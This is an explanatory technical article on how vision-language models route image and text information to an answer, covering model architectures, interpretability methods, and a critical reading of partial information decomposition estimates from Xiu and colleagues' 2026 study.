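# How multimodal models reach the same correct answer by different internal routes

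## What happens between the image and the answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Most current ones join an image encoder to a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. Researchers usually compare these models by accuracy, the share of benchmark questions they answer correctly. Accuracy doesn't show how a model arrives at an answer, and two models may reach the same correct answer in different ways.

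In one example from *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) gave four models a map and a multiple-choice question whose answer was Massachusetts. All four answered correctly. The researchers estimated how much of the information behind each answer came from the image, from the text, and only from the two together. For three of the models, the answer seemed to come from the combination. For the fourth, Google's Gemma 3, the text alone favoured Vermont, and the map apparently shifted the answer to Massachusetts. Whether these are two ways of solving one problem depends on what happens inside the models and on what counts as a "way".

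### From pixels to tokens

LLaVA-1.5, an open model used throughout this research, is a good example because its design is simple. Suppose its input is the map, followed by a question with four options and an instruction to reply with a letter only.

The image encoder processes the picture first. In LLaVA-1.5 it is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patches, arranged in 24 rows of 24, each 14 by 14 pixels. It outputs one vector per patch, and because it has its own attention layers, each vector also reflects the patch's surroundings. A small two-layer network, the projector, then converts these vectors into the format that the language model takes as input. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*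 (2025) uses the same arrangement of encoder, projector and 576 outputs.

Later parts of the network can't recover detail that the encoder drops, because they have no access to the pixels. This is a practical concern for maps. According to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), encoders that learn by matching images to text fail to preserve fine-grained information about location. Meta therefore passed on features from five intermediate layers of its encoder along with the final ones.

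The text needs fewer processing steps than the image. The software splits it into words and word fragments and looks up a vector for each in a table. LLaVA-1.5 then puts all the vectors in one sequence, with the 576 image vectors first and the text vectors after them. Each item in the sequence is called a token, whether it came from the text or the image. A question with four short options might take up 60 tokens, in which case the image makes up about nine tenths of the sequence.

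Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL accepts images of different sizes, so the number of image tokens varies. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that the image vectors still enter the language model's context just as word vectors do. Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, merges each two-by-two block of encoder features into a single token, according to *Counting Circuits* (2026).

### Layers, attention and the last token

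The language model processes the row of tokens in a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 and 40 in the larger. At each layer the model holds one vector for each token, and this vector is the token's hidden state. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update from one layer to the next, with some technical details left out, as

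$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. The layer adds the attention module's output, $a_i^{\ell}$, and a feed-forward network's output, $f_i^{\ell}$, to the old state. The feed-forward network works on each token separately.

Attention is how one token reads another. From each hidden state the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three vectors with different jobs. The match between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key sets how much weight $j$ gets, and token $i$ receives the weighted sum of the values:

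$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to one, and $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If token $i$ attends to only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, called attention heads, and each head computes its queries, keys and values differently.

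The mask $M_{ij}$ is zero when token $j$ is at or before token $i$. When $j$ comes later, the mask is minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In LLaVA-1.5 the image precedes the question, so question tokens can attend to image tokens but not the reverse.

The hidden states of the image tokens are the same at every layer, whether the question asks for the name of a state or the colour of the sea. So anything that depends on both the picture and the question, such as finding the relevant part of the map, has to happen at the text tokens.

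As Zhang and colleagues point out, attention is the only module that moves information between positions. The model produces its answer at the last token of the input, so information from the image must reach that token through attention. The last token can attend to the image tokens itself (the direct path), or the question tokens can attend to the image tokens first and the last token can then attend to the question tokens (the text-mediated path). A network can use both paths.

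At the top layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix with one row for each word fragment in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. The answer letters A to D are four entries among tens of thousands. To study a multiple-choice question, Xiu and colleagues score the candidate answers and rescale the scores to add up to one. If the letters had probabilities of 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the rescaled values would be 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625.

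Accuracy reflects only the token the model outputs. If one model gives A a probability of 0.75 and another gives it 0.30, with the rest spread over B, C and D, both output A and the benchmark records the same result. Accuracy therefore misses some differences between models that are visible in their output probabilities, even without examining their internals.

### Two ways of letting the image in

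According to *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025), placing image tokens in the text sequence has become the dominant design. The LLaVA and Qwen-VL families and InternVL3 use it. Meta's Llama 3.2-Vision is the main exception among the models that matter here. It keeps the image out of the sequence and gives the text tokens access to it through extra cross-attention layers. This approach predates LLaVA, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) traces it to ViLBERT and LXMERT, two early vision-language networks, and to the later Flamingo.

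In a cross-attention layer, the queries come from the text tokens, while the keys and values come from the image vectors. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta placed one cross-attention layer after every fourth ordinary layer, so a language model with 32 ordinary layers has eight of them. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026) explain in *FG-TRACER* that every text token can attend to every image vector in these layers. In the ordinary layers, the text tokens attend only to one another, under the usual mask.

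In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens pass through every layer alongside the text, and their hidden states change as they go. Llama 3.2-Vision uses cross-attention, where Böhle and colleagues note that the image vectors receive no lasting updates. Each cross-attention layer computes new keys and values from the same vectors. Researchers can therefore compare what LLaVA-1.5's image tokens hold at layers 5 and 20, but in Llama 3.2-Vision only the text tokens change from layer to layer. In both designs, the last token can read the image directly or read question tokens that did so earlier. Llama 3.2-Vision's tokens read the image in the cross-attention layers.

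The two models were also trained differently. Meta's engineers froze the language model's weights while they trained the visual parts, to preserve its performance on text. In LLaVA-1.5, the language model was also adjusted during the second stage of training. The two models have different encoders, language models and training data as well, so a difference in their behaviour may not be due to where the image enters.

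Some recent models add image information at more than one layer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a technique called DeepStack, in which the image tokens sit in the sequence as usual, but the model also takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. IBM's Granite models do something similar. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that these designs differ in what they add at the later layers. The original DeepStack added extra crops at higher resolution, whereas Qwen3-VL adds features of the same grid of patches from other depths of the encoder. This can mislead experimenters who are tracing information, because if they swap the image vectors only at the bottom of Qwen3-VL, the original image's features still enter one layer up.

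### What "different routes" can mean

The claim that two models reach an answer by different routes can mean three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

Saying that two models reach the same answer by different routes can mean that they draw on different sources of information. Suppose two models are shown a photograph of a ripe banana and asked what colour it is. Both output "yellow", so their answers to this photograph don't distinguish them. When they are then shown an unripe banana, one outputs "green" and the other outputs "yellow" again. The first model's answers depend on the picture, while the second's, at least for bananas, depend on the wording of the question and on what bananas usually look like in the training data.

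It can also be a claim about the path, which is the set of tokens and layers that information passes through. Suppose two models both output "green" for the unripe banana. In one, the last token reads the colour from the image tokens in a late layer. In the other, the "banana" token picks up the colour early on, and the last token reads it from there. Both models depend on the image to the same degree, and they could agree on every photograph.

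A claim that models take different routes can also be about the algorithm, the steps of the computation. A model might identify Massachusetts by its outline or by its position below Vermont and New Hampshire. Both computations depend on the map, and both could run through the same tokens in the same layers. But if the picture showed only the state's outline, without its neighbours, only the first method could still identify it.

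Here, a route is the way information from the image and text reaches the answer, as identified by a stated measurement, so every claim about a route includes the method used. Identifying a mechanism requires more, because a mechanism is the computation that produces the answer, specified precisely enough to predict the effect of changing parts of it.

### Observing and intervening

The natural way to test whether an answer depends on the image or the question is to change one, hold the other fixed, and record whether the answer changes. For instance, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, flip a photograph horizontally so that the correct answer changes from "left" to "right" while the question stays the same. Xiu and colleagues replace one of the two inputs with noise to see what the model predicts from the other. This is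 a harsher test, since a model may respond to noise in ways that have little to do with its normal behaviour, and they acknowledge that such runs only approximate a model with one input. Both methods can show that the image affected the answer, but they can't show what path the information took through the network, because they examine only inputs and outputs.

One way to study a model's internal route is to read its hidden states. A common technique, the logit lens, applies the model's final output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. Another technique trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from the hidden state. If a probe can recover "Massachusetts" from a question token at layer 15, the information is present there, but it may never reach the last token.

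The other method is to change the hidden states, or the connections between them, and observe the output. Attention knockout blocks chosen tokens from attending to others, while causal patching replaces hidden states with those from a run on a different input. Patching comes closer to showing which path a model normally uses. Salazar and colleagues caution that an unchanged answer after a path is blocked may only mean that the model had another path available.

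Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) build their argument in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* on this difference between observing and intervening. They use a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with associations on the lowest rung, the effects of interventions on the next, and claims about what would have happened in one particular case at the top. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. A successful probe shows that a fact can be decoded from a layer, but not what the layer does. Intervening successfully on part of a model shows that changing that part changes the output under the conditions tested. This does not establish that the part is *the* mechanism, since other parts might have the same effect and other inputs might give a different result. The estimates for the map question are low on this ladder. Xiu and colleagues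 altered inputs to obtain them, but describe them as correlational.

Claims about which algorithm a model uses need the most evidence, because many algorithms are compatible with the result of any single reading or swap. It helps to test a hypothesis specific enough to be proved wrong. If a model finds Massachusetts by its neighbours, some of its hidden states should carry the positions of Vermont and New Hampshire. Replacing those with hidden states from a map where the positions differ should then change the answer in a predictable way. The swap would affect a model that matched outlines much less. Joshi and colleagues compare the general situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

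## Measuring what the image, the text and their combination contribute

The estimates for the map question come from partial information decomposition (PID), which splits the information two sources carry about an output into four parts. Here the sources are the image and the text, and the output is the model's answer. PID builds on mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

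### Mutual information

Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about an output $Y$ that comes from knowing an input $X$. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that is A, B, C or D equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. If $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known, then

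$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" to half of a benchmark's questions and "no" to the rest. The text carries 1 bit of information about the model's answer if the question's wording determines it, and 0 bits if the two are unrelated. An input can't remove more uncertainty than there is, so with four options the maximum is 2 bits.

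Mutual information is an average over many inputs, so it describes a model's answers to a whole dataset. Each question contributes one term to the average, and that term can be negative or larger than the ceiling.

Co-information is the information in the image plus the information in the text, minus the information in both together. A positive value means that the two sources overlap, and a negative value means that they provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone. A value of zero is ambiguous, because overlap between the sources and the extra information from combining them may both be present and cancel out.

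### The four parts

Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced PID in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) to separate these effects. Redundancy, $R$, is information that the image and the text each carry. Unique information is information that only one of them carries, $U_1$ for the image and $U_2$ for the text. Synergy, $S$, is information that is available only when the two are taken together. With $X_1$ for the image and $X_2$ for the text, the parts must satisfy

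$$\begin{aligned} I(X_1,X_2;Y) &= R+U_1+U_2+S \\ I(X_1;Y) &= R+U_1 \\ I(X_2;Y) &= R+U_2 \end{aligned}$$

The co-information therefore equals $R-S$. The three equations have four unknowns, so we have to define one of the parts before we can calculate the others.

In *Quantifying unique information* (2013), Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues judged Williams and Beer's measure of redundancy to be seriously flawed. If two people each toss a coin and the output is the pair of results, the measure assigns 1 bit of redundancy, even though the tosses share no information.

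Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a replacement that starts from a decision problem. One person sees only the image and another sees only the text. Each chooses an action, and the reward depends on the action and on $Y$. The image has unique information if, for some set of actions and rewards, the person who sees the image does better on average. Whether such a set exists depends only on how the image relates to $Y$ and how the text relates to $Y$, not on which images go with which texts. They therefore required unique information and redundancy to depend only on those two relations, so only synergy can depend on the pairing.

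To turn this into a definition, let $P$ be the actual distribution of images, texts and answers. Let $\Delta_P$ be the set of all distributions $Q$ that match $P$ on the pair $(X_1,Y)$ and on the pair $(X_2,Y)$, however they combine images with texts. Bertschinger and colleagues define synergy by comparing the real distribution with the member of this set in which the two sources together reveal least about the answer:

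$$S = I_P(X_1,X_2;Y) - \min_{Q} I_Q(X_1,X_2;Y)$$

Unique information is the least that one source can add to the other under any $Q$ in the set:

$$U_1 = \min_{Q} I_Q(X_1;Y\mid X_2), \qquad U_2 = \min_{Q} I_Q(X_2;Y\mid X_1)$$

Redundancy is the largest co-information that any of these distributions allows:

$$R = \max_{Q}\big[\,I_Q(X_1;Y) + I_Q(X_2;Y) - I_Q(X_1,X_2;Y)\,\big]$$

They proved that any $Q$ that solves one of these problems solves them all, and that none of the four parts can be negative.

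### Four small examples

The definitions are easiest to follow with two coins as the sources and a single bit as the output. Both sources show the same toss in the first example below, while the coins are fair and independent in the others.

| Output | $R$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: both sources show the same coin, and the output repeats it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One source only: the output repeats the first coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
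| Exclusive-or (XOR): the output is 1 if the coins differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND: the output is 1 if both coins show 1 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

For XOR, knowing either coin alone leaves the output at fifty-fifty, so neither source carries any information by itself. If the output were instead a third, independent coin, it would have the same relation to each source, and the two sources together would carry no information about it. The minimum in the definition of $S$ is therefore zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

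The output of AND is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits, and the two coins together determine it completely. If the first coin shows 0, the output must be 0, but if it shows 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Seeing the first coin therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so that coin carries 0.311 bits about the output, as does the second.

We can find the synergy by comparing the original distribution with one in which the coins always agree. Half the time, both coins show 0 and the output is 0. The other half, both show 1 and the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each coin keeps its original relation to the output, but the second coin now adds no information about the output beyond what the first provides. The joint information falls from 0.811 to 0.311 bits. The difference, 0.5 bits, is the synergy, and the remaining 0.311 bits are redundancy.

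Something close to XOR occurs in multiple-choice benchmarks. Suppose half the pictures show a red car and half a blue one, and the options are sometimes "A. red, B. blue" and sometimes the other way round. A model that sees the colour and picks the matching letter has 1 bit of synergy, because neither the picture nor the list of options alone predicts the letter. If the options always came in the same order, the letter would depend only on the picture, and the same bit would count as $U_1$. A model can therefore have a high $S$ just by matching something in the picture to a letter.

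### The dispute over redundancy

Researchers still disagree about how to define the parts. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that the axioms of PID don't determine a single measure. *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) describes the existing measures as unsatisfactory for the general case of many sources and proposes a different definition of unique information. There are now enough competing measures to warrant a comprehensive review, *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026).

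For two sources, the consistency equations limit how much the choice of definition can change. If one definition gives 0.1 bits more redundancy than another, it must also give 0.1 bits more synergy and 0.1 bits less of each kind of unique information. For copy, one source only and XOR, any such shift would make a part negative, so every non-negative decomposition gives the same answer. For AND, non-negative decompositions can differ, because the equations also allow $R = 0$, $U_1 = U_2 = 0.311$ and $S = 0.189$.

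Bertschinger and colleagues rule out that alternative with their requirement about the pairing. They also prove that, among continuous, non-negative measures that meet the requirement, theirs gives the smallest $R$ and $S$ and the largest $U_1$ and $U_2$. Any other such measure would therefore give at least as much synergy for a model. They admit that intuition doesn't always favour their measure. In an example with two correlated dice, it gives different values from a rival measure, and they had no argument for which behaves more sensibly.

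### From a model's answers to four numbers

Xiu and colleagues use the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues. To apply it to vision-language models, they adapted BATCH, an estimator from Liang, Cheng and colleagues' *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023). BATCH is designed for large datasets with continuous inputs, but it requires a finite set of outputs, so their analysis covers only multiple-choice questions.

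For each question, the researchers average the vectors of all image tokens into one vector and do the same for the text tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, this turns 576 image vectors into one. These averages are the sources $X_1$ and $X_2$. Only the estimator receives them, and the vision-language model runs on the full sequence.

The model then runs once with the real image and text, once with noise replacing every image vector, and once with noise replacing every text vector. The last two runs are single-modality probes. The researchers draw the noise from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, in each dimension, as the replaced modality's vectors across the dataset. This keeps the vectors at their usual scale, but it doesn't reproduce token order or the correlations between dimensions, so the noise doesn't resemble any real picture or sentence.

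Rescaling each run's option scores to add up to one can make a guess look confident. If the letters A to D had probabilities of 0.06, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, A would be rescaled to 0.75, although the four letters together had a probability of only 0.08. Xiu and colleagues therefore replace the prediction with a uniform one, 0.25 for each of four options, when the total before rescaling is below 0.3.

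This rule probably matters most when noise replaces the text. The noise also removes the options and the instruction to reply with a letter, so little in the input prompts the model to output A, B, C or D. If the image-only prediction becomes uniform for this reason, the estimator detects no information in the image alone, and it counts whatever the image adds to the text as synergy. Xiu and colleagues do find that $U_1$ is small across their benchmarks.

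The threshold also creates a jump. A total of 0.31 leaves a prediction unchanged, but a total of 0.29 replaces it with the uniform one. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, object that this change is unrelated to the underlying evidence. In their study of models that process video and audio, they instead mix the prediction with the uniform one in proportion to how far the total falls below the threshold. With a total of 0.15, half the threshold, a prediction of 0.80 for one of four options would become 0.525.

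The estimator also needs the overall frequency of each answer. Counting the top-ranked option for each question would distort this frequency. For example, if a model gave every option equal probability on every question and the software broke ties by taking the first letter, the model would appear to choose A every time. Xiu and colleagues avoid this by averaging each option's probability across questions.

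### How BATCH finds the distribution

The estimator has to search $\Delta_P$ for the distribution in which image and text together reveal least about the answer. It works on batches of 256 questions. For each answer $y$, a small neural network fills a table of 256 by 256 entries, in which the entry for image $i$ and text $j$ stands for the probability of that combination with that answer:

$$A[i][j][y] = \exp\!\big(f_1(x_1^{(i)},y)\cdot f_2(x_2^{(j)},y)\big)$$

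Most of these combinations never occur in the dataset, where each image has its own question, but they're needed because $\Delta_P$ includes every possible pairing. Sinkhorn's algorithm then repeatedly rescales the rows to match the image-only predictions and the columns to match the text-only predictions. Gradient descent adjusts the network to lower the joint information in the table. Xiu and colleagues train the network on three quarters of each dataset and use the rest to compute the four parts.

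If $\tilde Q$ is the fitted distribution, then

$$\begin{aligned} U_1 &= I_{\tilde Q}(X_1,X_2;Y) - I_P(X_2;Y) \\ U_2 &= I_{\tilde Q}(X_1,X_2;Y) - I_P(X_1;Y) \\ S &= I_P(X_1,X_2;Y) - I_{\tilde Q}(X_1,X_2;Y) \end{aligned}$$

The paper's formula for redundancy contains a mistake. It sets $R$ equal to $I_{\tilde Q}(X_1,X_2;Y)$, the joint information under the fitted distribution. When the output simply repeats the first coin, this formula gives 1 bit of redundancy with an irrelevant second coin, on top of 1 bit of unique information, for an output that has only 1 bit of entropy. In general, the four parts would exceed the total by $U_1+U_2$. The formula that fits the consistency equations is the co-information under $\tilde Q$:

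$$R = I_P(X_1;Y) + I_P(X_2;Y) - I_{\tilde Q}(X_1,X_2;Y)$$

This also agrees with the definition of $R$ that Xiu and colleagues give earlier in their paper. The appendix by Liang and colleagues contains the same faulty line, so the error was probably copied. The published results don't seem to come from the printed formula, because some of them combine an $R$ of zero with large values of $U_1$ and $U_2$. Under that formula, neither value could be above zero when $R$ is zero.

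### How accurate the estimates are

Liang and colleagues tested BATCH on problems with known answers. It recovered the exact values for AND, OR and XOR, but was less accurate on synthetic data with 100-dimensional inputs. When the output depended only on the combination of the sources, BATCH returned 0.15 bits of synergy against a reference value of 0.56, along with 0.11 bits of redundancy where there should have been none. When the output depended only on shared information, it returned 0.29 bits of redundancy against a reference value of 0.58. The reference values come from an upper bound, so they may be somewhat too high. In both cases BATCH still identified the largest part correctly.

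The same paper applied BATCH and a second estimator, CVX, to VQA 2.0, a benchmark of questions about photographs. CVX sorts the inputs into clusters, then solves the optimisation problem exactly. Synergy was the largest part with both estimators, but it made up about 75% of the total with CVX and 33% with BATCH. So the ranking of the parts is more trustworthy than their sizes or percentages. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) reports that a newer method is more accurate on synthetic data.

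Too little training could also cause errors. The training portion of PMC-VQA, a benchmark of medical images, has 1,500 questions. With batches of 256 and eight passes through the data, the network receives fewer than 50 updates if it is updated once per batch, as in the original algorithm. If training stops before the joint information reaches its minimum, the estimates of $U_1$ and $U_2$ are too high, and those of $R$ and $S$ are too low.

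Xiu and colleagues tested two of their choices on four models. They replaced the average of the token vectors with the last hidden state or with the maximum in each dimension, and changed the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and to 0.4. They report $S$ for MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and $U_2$ for PMC-VQA.

| Model | $S$ on MMBench, all settings | $U_2$ on PMC-VQA, all settings |
|---|---|---|
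| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.112 | 0.665 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.088 | 0.893 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.167–0.173 | 1.864 |
| Cambrian-34B | 0.606–0.637 | 0.698 |

These changes are far too small to explain the gap in synergy between Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. The threshold result makes sense if the options nearly always receive either almost all of the probability or almost none. The pooling result is more surprising, because most of the values agreed to three decimal places even though different vectors went into the estimator. This suggests that the estimates depend largely on the three sets of predictions and hardly at all on the vectors. If so, the choice of noise is the most important thing to check, because it affects two of the three sets and neither test varied it.

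### Synergy without correct answers

The PID calculation doesn't use the correct answers to the benchmark questions. Xiu and colleagues use those only to measure accuracy, and they present PID as a description of the process that complements the accuracy score. Suppose one model outputs the XOR of two coin flips and another always outputs the opposite. If XOR is the right answer, the first model is always right and the second always wrong, but both have exactly 1 bit of synergy. Similarly, swapping A and B in all of a model's outputs would leave its information profile unchanged but could greatly reduce its accuracy.

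A high $S$ therefore means that the answer depends on the image and the text jointly, whether or not the model combines them sensibly. The image can still matter when $U_1$ is low. In the XOR example, both unique parts are zero, but removing either source makes the output unpredictable. Liang and colleagues found that trained models with a high unique value for one input lost accuracy when that input was missing. Some models with a low unique value also lost accuracy, and their synergy helped to explain the loss.

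### Noise is not a missing image

In the definitions, the text-only prediction has a precise meaning. It is the average of the full predictions over all the images that could accompany the text:

$$P(y\mid x_2) = \sum_{x_1} P(x_1\mid x_2)\,P(y\mid x_1,x_2)$$

Liang and colleagues approximated this by training a separate classifier on each source. A single-modality probe instead measures how the model reacts to an input that never occurs in the dataset. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 whenever it has a real image, but becomes certain when the image is noise, choosing A for half of the questions and B for the others. The full predictions then carry no information about the answer, while the text-only predictions carry 1 bit. Two sources together can't provide less information than one of them alone, so these values can't be decomposed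 into non-negative parts, and the formulas give $U_1+S=-1$.

The probes' predictions can also be inconsistent with each other. If the image-only predictions are uniform, so that each option has an overall frequency of 25%, but the text-only predictions give A an overall frequency of 40%, no joint distribution can match both. $\Delta_P$ is then empty, and Sinkhorn's algorithm can't satisfy both constraints.

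With the corrected formula for $R$, the four estimates always add up to the total, so contradictions like these show up as negative parts. If the software sets negative parts to zero, the remaining parts add up to more than the total. This may have happened in one of the published case studies, where Gemma 3 has an $R$ of exactly zero and the four parts sum to 2.44, although four answer options allow at most 2 bits. The numbers may instead be one question's contribution to the average, which can exceed 2 bits. The paper gives no rule for negative estimates and doesn't explain how it assigns four values to a single question. Fang and colleagues, who also use BATCH on individual examples, state that the contributions can be negative and set the negative ones to zero. They treat the contributions as diagnostic signals and don't claim that they meet the axioms of PID.

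### A description of behaviour

Xiu and colleagues' slides list five inputs to the estimator: the averaged image vector, the averaged text vector, and the predictions from the three runs. The vectors are inputs to the language model and the predictions are its outputs, so none of the five records what happens in the layers between. Two networks with the same vectors and the same predictions in all three runs would therefore have the same profile, however different their internal computations were.

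Different circuits could compute the XOR of the two coins. One could check whether at least one coin shows 1 and whether both do, and output 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another could add the two values and keep the remainder after dividing by two. A third could look up the answer in a four-row table. All three have 1 bit of synergy. Similarly, a vision-language model could have the same value of $S$ whether it uses the direct path or the text-mediated path.

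The profile summarises how a model behaves with intact inputs and with one input masked. It can identify a route only in the sense of showing which sources the answer draws on, provided the claim mentions the masking. In a separate analysis, Xiu and colleagues use the logit lens to observe the hidden states layer by layer, but they do not change those states.

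## Two questions that several models answer correctly in different ways

In an appendix, Xiu and colleagues examine how four models answer two questions, one about a map and one about a photograph of a car. The models are Gemma3-4B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. They counted an answer as correct if the first token of the output was the right letter.

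### The map of Massachusetts

The map question comes from MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning. Xiu and colleagues call the question a classic fusion task because a model has to connect a state's shape on the map with a name in the text, and neither input is enough alone.

All four models answered correctly, although Gemma favoured Vermont when noise replaced the map. Llama and both Qwen models had high synergy, whereas Gemma had no synergy and high $U_2$, the information unique to the text.

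Xiu and colleagues conclude that the models used two different strategies. Llama and Qwen fused the image and the text and derived the answer from the combination. Gemma arbitrated between an answer supported by the text and a different one supported by the image, and it gave the image's answer. The researchers suggest that arbitration may be an efficient strategy, common in smaller models or those that rely more on language.

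The distinction is intuitive, but synergy is a poor test for it, because arbitration usually produces synergy too. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and the text suggests "yes" half the time. The picture is clear for half of the questions, and then the model follows the picture, which shows "yes" or "no" equally often and independently of the text. When the picture is unclear, the model follows the text. The two inputs together determine the answer, so they carry 1 bit. The picture alone carries 0.5 bits. The text agrees with the answer three quarters of the time, which amounts to 0.189 bits. Therefore

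$$R - S = 0.5 + 0.189 - 1 = -0.311$$

Redundancy can't be negative, so $S$ is at least 0.311 bits under any definition of the parts. The synergy arises because the picture determines whether the text matters.

If the picture were always clear, there would be no synergy, but the text would also have no influence on the answer, so $U_2$ would be zero, whereas Gemma's was high. A model can have high $U_1$, high $U_2$ and no synergy if each input determines a different part of the answer. For example, the image might determine whether the answer is one of the first two options or one of the last two, and the text might determine which of that pair to pick. If all four options were equally likely, each input would contribute 1 bit of unique information, and the inputs would never conflict.

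Gemma's answer even looks like synergy in the ordinary sense, because Gemma gave the correct letter only when it had both the map and the text. The text alone favoured Vermont. The map alone can't favour the letter for Massachusetts, because the noise that replaces the text also removes the list of options.

### One rule that looks like two strategies

A single way of combining evidence can also produce both patterns. Suppose two models start with probabilities based on the text, multiply each by how well the option fits the map, and rescale the results to add up to one. In both models, Massachusetts fits the map 50 times better than any other option. The models differ only in their text-based probabilities.

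From the text alone, one model assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of the four options. After the multiplication, Massachusetts has a probability of 0.94. The other model starts with 0.70 on Vermont and 0.10 on each of the other three options. It ends with 0.85 on Massachusetts and 0.12 on Vermont.

Both models follow the same rule, although the one without a preference appears to fuse the inputs and the other appears to correct a wrong initial guess. If each letter is equally common across the benchmark, we can measure the information in a prediction as 2 bits minus its entropy. In the model without a preference, the text contributes nothing and the image adds 1.60 bits. In the other, the text contributes 0.64 bits and the image adds 0.59. The image has the same strength in both models and the computation is the same, so a smaller gain from combining the inputs may reflect a stronger initial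 guess.

### Why the text can be informative and wrong

Text can carry a lot of unique information even when it favours a different answer from the one the model gives, partly because PID describes the model's answers to a whole dataset and not a single answer such as "Massachusetts".

The text of a question can help us predict a model's answers on average but mislead us in a particular case. Suppose a benchmark paired the same question with 100 maps, and a model answered "Vermont" for 79 of them. If other questions usually led to other answers, the wording of a question would help us predict the model's answer, but it would still mislead us about the map of Massachusetts.

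However, if images often change the answer the model would give from the text alone, the text should carry less information about the model's final answers. The estimates don't include this effect, because the text's contribution comes from the run with a noise image, and those predictions aren't compared with the model's answers to real images.

In an extreme case, a model given noise in place of the image answers "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, always with certainty. Real images reverse half of the answers in each group, and the image alone favours neither answer. With real images, the final answer is therefore the XOR of the answer from the text alone and whether the image reverses it, so by the definition it has 1 bit of synergy and no unique information.

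The text-only predictions and the full-input predictions each carry 1 bit, so the estimator returns $U_2 = 1$ and $S = 0$, as if the image added nothing. Yet half of the model's answers change when the image is missing. There is no evidence that Gemma behaves like this across a benchmark, but the example shows that a model can have high $U_2$ and zero synergy while using the image heavily.

### The car and the window

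The other question comes from Reefknot, a benchmark that tests whether models describe relations between objects correctly. The model must choose the relation between a car and a window in a photograph from four options: A, "onto"; B, "through"; C, "on left of"; and D, "containing". The benchmark's label is B. Xiu and colleagues use the question to illustrate a task that depends on knowledge of language, because they regard the picture as relatively simple and the preposition as the difficult part.

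The appendix gives each model's predictions in the three runs and the four PID values. When noise replaced the text, every model gave each option a probability of 0.25. The table shows the probability of option A in the other two runs.

| Model | A, text only | A, image and text | $R$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.57 | 1.87 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
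| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.07 | 1.11 | 0.41 |

According to Xiu and colleagues, Gemma's high $U_2$ and lack of synergy show that it solved the problem almost entirely with its language prior, the expectations it has from the text alone. Llama and the Qwen models also relied on the text but still combined it with the image, and the smaller Qwen model reached a synergy of 0.95. The researchers see this as a persistent difference between model families, in which Llama and Qwen try to use the image even when a question seems solvable from language alone.

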